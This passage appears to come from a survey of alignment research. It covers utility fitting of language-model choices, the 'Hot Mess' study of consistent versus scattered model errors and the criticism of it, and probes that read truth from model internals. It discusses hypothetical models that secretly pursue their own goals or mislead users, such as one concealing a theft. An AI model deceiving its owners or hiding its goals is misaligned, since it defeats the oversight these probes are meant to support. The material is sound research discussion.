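where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time. Like the Boltzmann formula for human choice, it treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single set of utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues compared open and proprietary models of different sizes, including GPT-4o. Larger models had fewer cyclic preferences, and the utilities fitted to them predicted their choices better. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires. This is some evidence for the coherence argument's prediction that models can develop more coherent preferences without developers aiming for them.

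Forced choices are weaker evidence about completeness. A model that must name one of two outcomes cannot answer that it has no preference, so the design pushes its answers towards a complete ranking. The small-improvement test described earlier would be a better check.

The order of the options also affects the answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the results. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, the combined answers look like exact indifference, although they may not reflect any evaluation of the outcomes.

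In "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found a similar problem with surveys of cultural values in leading language models. The models' apparent preferences changed considerably with the format of the question, and their answers on some cultural dimensions poorly predicted their answers on others. If a model's choices change with the wording or format of a question while the outcomes stay the same, the utilities fitted to those choices partly reflect how the question was asked.

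The two findings are compatible because answers can form a nearly consistent ranking under one set of instructions and a different ranking under another. Richens and colleagues, citing earlier tests, state that current agents do not satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Those axioms are exact, so a model can violate them while a utility function still predicts most of its answers. More importantly for alignment, these studies record stated choices. A model's answers may favor one outcome over another even if the model does nothing to bring that outcome about when it has the chance.

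### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a misaligned system would pursue the wrong goal consistently over a long period. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models' errors look like that. They put the same question to a model many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its answers vary but average out to the correct one.

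Suppose a question has the correct answer A, and a model answers it ten times. With squared errors, as in the Brier score, the measure gives:

| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| B five times, C five times | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| A five times, B five times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

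Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on KL divergence and report that squared error gives similar patterns. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software that automatic tests could grade, and questions about safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

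Their most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, they split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered. The same was true of longer and shorter attempts at the same software repair.

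In the Qwen3 family, tested at up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a valley-shaped curve, then let each network take its own steps. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

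Scatter is easier to reduce than bias when a system can try again. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a science question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often cannot average over attempts, because it cannot undo the first one. A larger reasoning budget also made models' errors slightly less scattered, except for Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference in scatter between naturally long and short answers.

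Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. They therefore want more research on badly specified training objectives. They believe their own tasks had well-specified objectives and expect bias to dominate where the objective is wrong.

### Disputes over the "hot mess" result

RobertM argues in the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure has little to do with coherence in the usual sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Similarly, the most accurate model in the last row of the table above has the highest error-incoherence.

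Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence in the theorems about preference. It measures whether a model repeats its mistakes, not whether a utility function fits the model's choices. A robot that always pays to go from bridge to tunnel to ferry and back to bridge has circular preferences, but its variance is zero because it does the same thing every time.

RobertM also argues that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments, and that the small networks' bias came from a lack of skill rather than a different goal. He concludes that the results are almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. He accepts that the study could honestly have reported that error-incoherence increased with task length.

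Two of the study's authors replied under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The other apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the study. He argued that developers try to reduce total error regardless of how it divides into bias and variance, so the split remains an open question even as models improve. In his view, a model secretly pursuing its own goal would repeatedly produce the same unwanted result, and its errors would appear as bias. He would also rather face the nearly faultless model in RobertM's example than one with consistent errors, because any unwanted goal the nearly faultless model had would differ between runs.

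That reply answers part of the objection. Levine reports that the length of software tasks AI systems complete about half the time has risen from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours. This improvement is compatible with rising error-incoherence, because a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of its remaining errors is scattered. But how dangerous a system is depends on how much of its error is consistent, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total. A commenter added that a capable agent can tolerate some incoherence if it is skilled enough to limit the damage.

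*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* accepts that longer reasoning correlates with more varied answers, but denies that this reveals anything about the models. It suggests that the questions may explain the correlation. Perhaps only one or two of the four answers to a question can be defended in a few lines, while a page of reasoning can make any of them look plausible. Anyone who reasoned at length would then give more varied answers.

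Another post, *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The difference in causes matters for the comparison with industrial accidents, because engineers prevent accidents by finding their causes. The correlation is still useful for deciding which outputs to check. It is a poor basis for forecasting whether future systems will have stable goals, since the experiments gave every model a task with a known right answer and none tested for goals of the model's own.

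### Looking for truth inside a model

Researchers can inspect a language model's internal states in a way that they cannot inspect a person's. The model represents each piece of a sentence as a long list of numbers, which changes from one layer of the network to the next. A *probe* is a small separate program that predicts a fact about the sentence using only some of these numbers. If the numbers for true sentences tend to lie on one side of a boundary and those for false sentences on the other, researchers can train a probe to tell them apart.

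Such a probe might answer the owner's question about the diamond in the vault even if the model's words were false. But a boundary that separates true sentences from false ones need not represent truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, the probe's readings are mostly true.
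- *Coherence*: the readings are logically consistent or roughly obey the probability axioms, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning does not change them.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state to decide what to write.

Early probes show why accuracy is not enough. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when they trained the probes on some negated sentences.

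A probe can also fail by relying on coherence alone. Collin Burns and colleagues trained one without telling it which sentences were true, mainly by requiring its readings for a sentence and its negation to be consistent. This requirement can be applied without knowing the answers. For example, we know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. But many properties other than truth also meet the requirement. Being believed by most Westerners nearly meets it, and a probe that tracked that property would behave like the human simulator in the vault example. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was unreliable when they reworded sentences using negation.

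If models represented truth the same way on every subject, a single method could read their beliefs even about questions nobody can answer. Early evidence was discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction representing truth in a model's internal states could differ even between closely related statements about cities, depending on whether the statements contained a negation.

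In "Probing the Geometry of Truth" (2025), Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that some models lack a consistent direction of truth, but that more capable models represent truth more consistently, particularly under negation. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of them and on question-answering. The failures with negation therefore seem to be partly a limitation of earlier models. These results do not show that a probe would still work on a model that had learned to mislead its users.

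A researcher can test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief by changing the state and checking whether the output changes as it should. In an illustration from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the researcher shifts the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. Marks and Tegmark similarly altered a model's internal states while it judged whether statements were true. A general test is harder to design because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. For example, better information about the diamond would help an honest model report a theft and a dishonest one conceal it.

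A model's credences might change during training, or within a conversation as it reads new information. Herrmann and Levinstein leave such updating out of their four criteria because they consider methods for comparing a model's beliefs over time too undeveloped to set a standard. A probe could therefore meet all four criteria without showing that the model conditionalises.

The choice of test questions limits every result of this kind. Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on statements whose truth they already know, and most of these are statements that people believe and can easily look up. An owner most needs a probe when the model has information she lacks, as with the stolen diamond, and in those cases she has no answer of her own to check it against.
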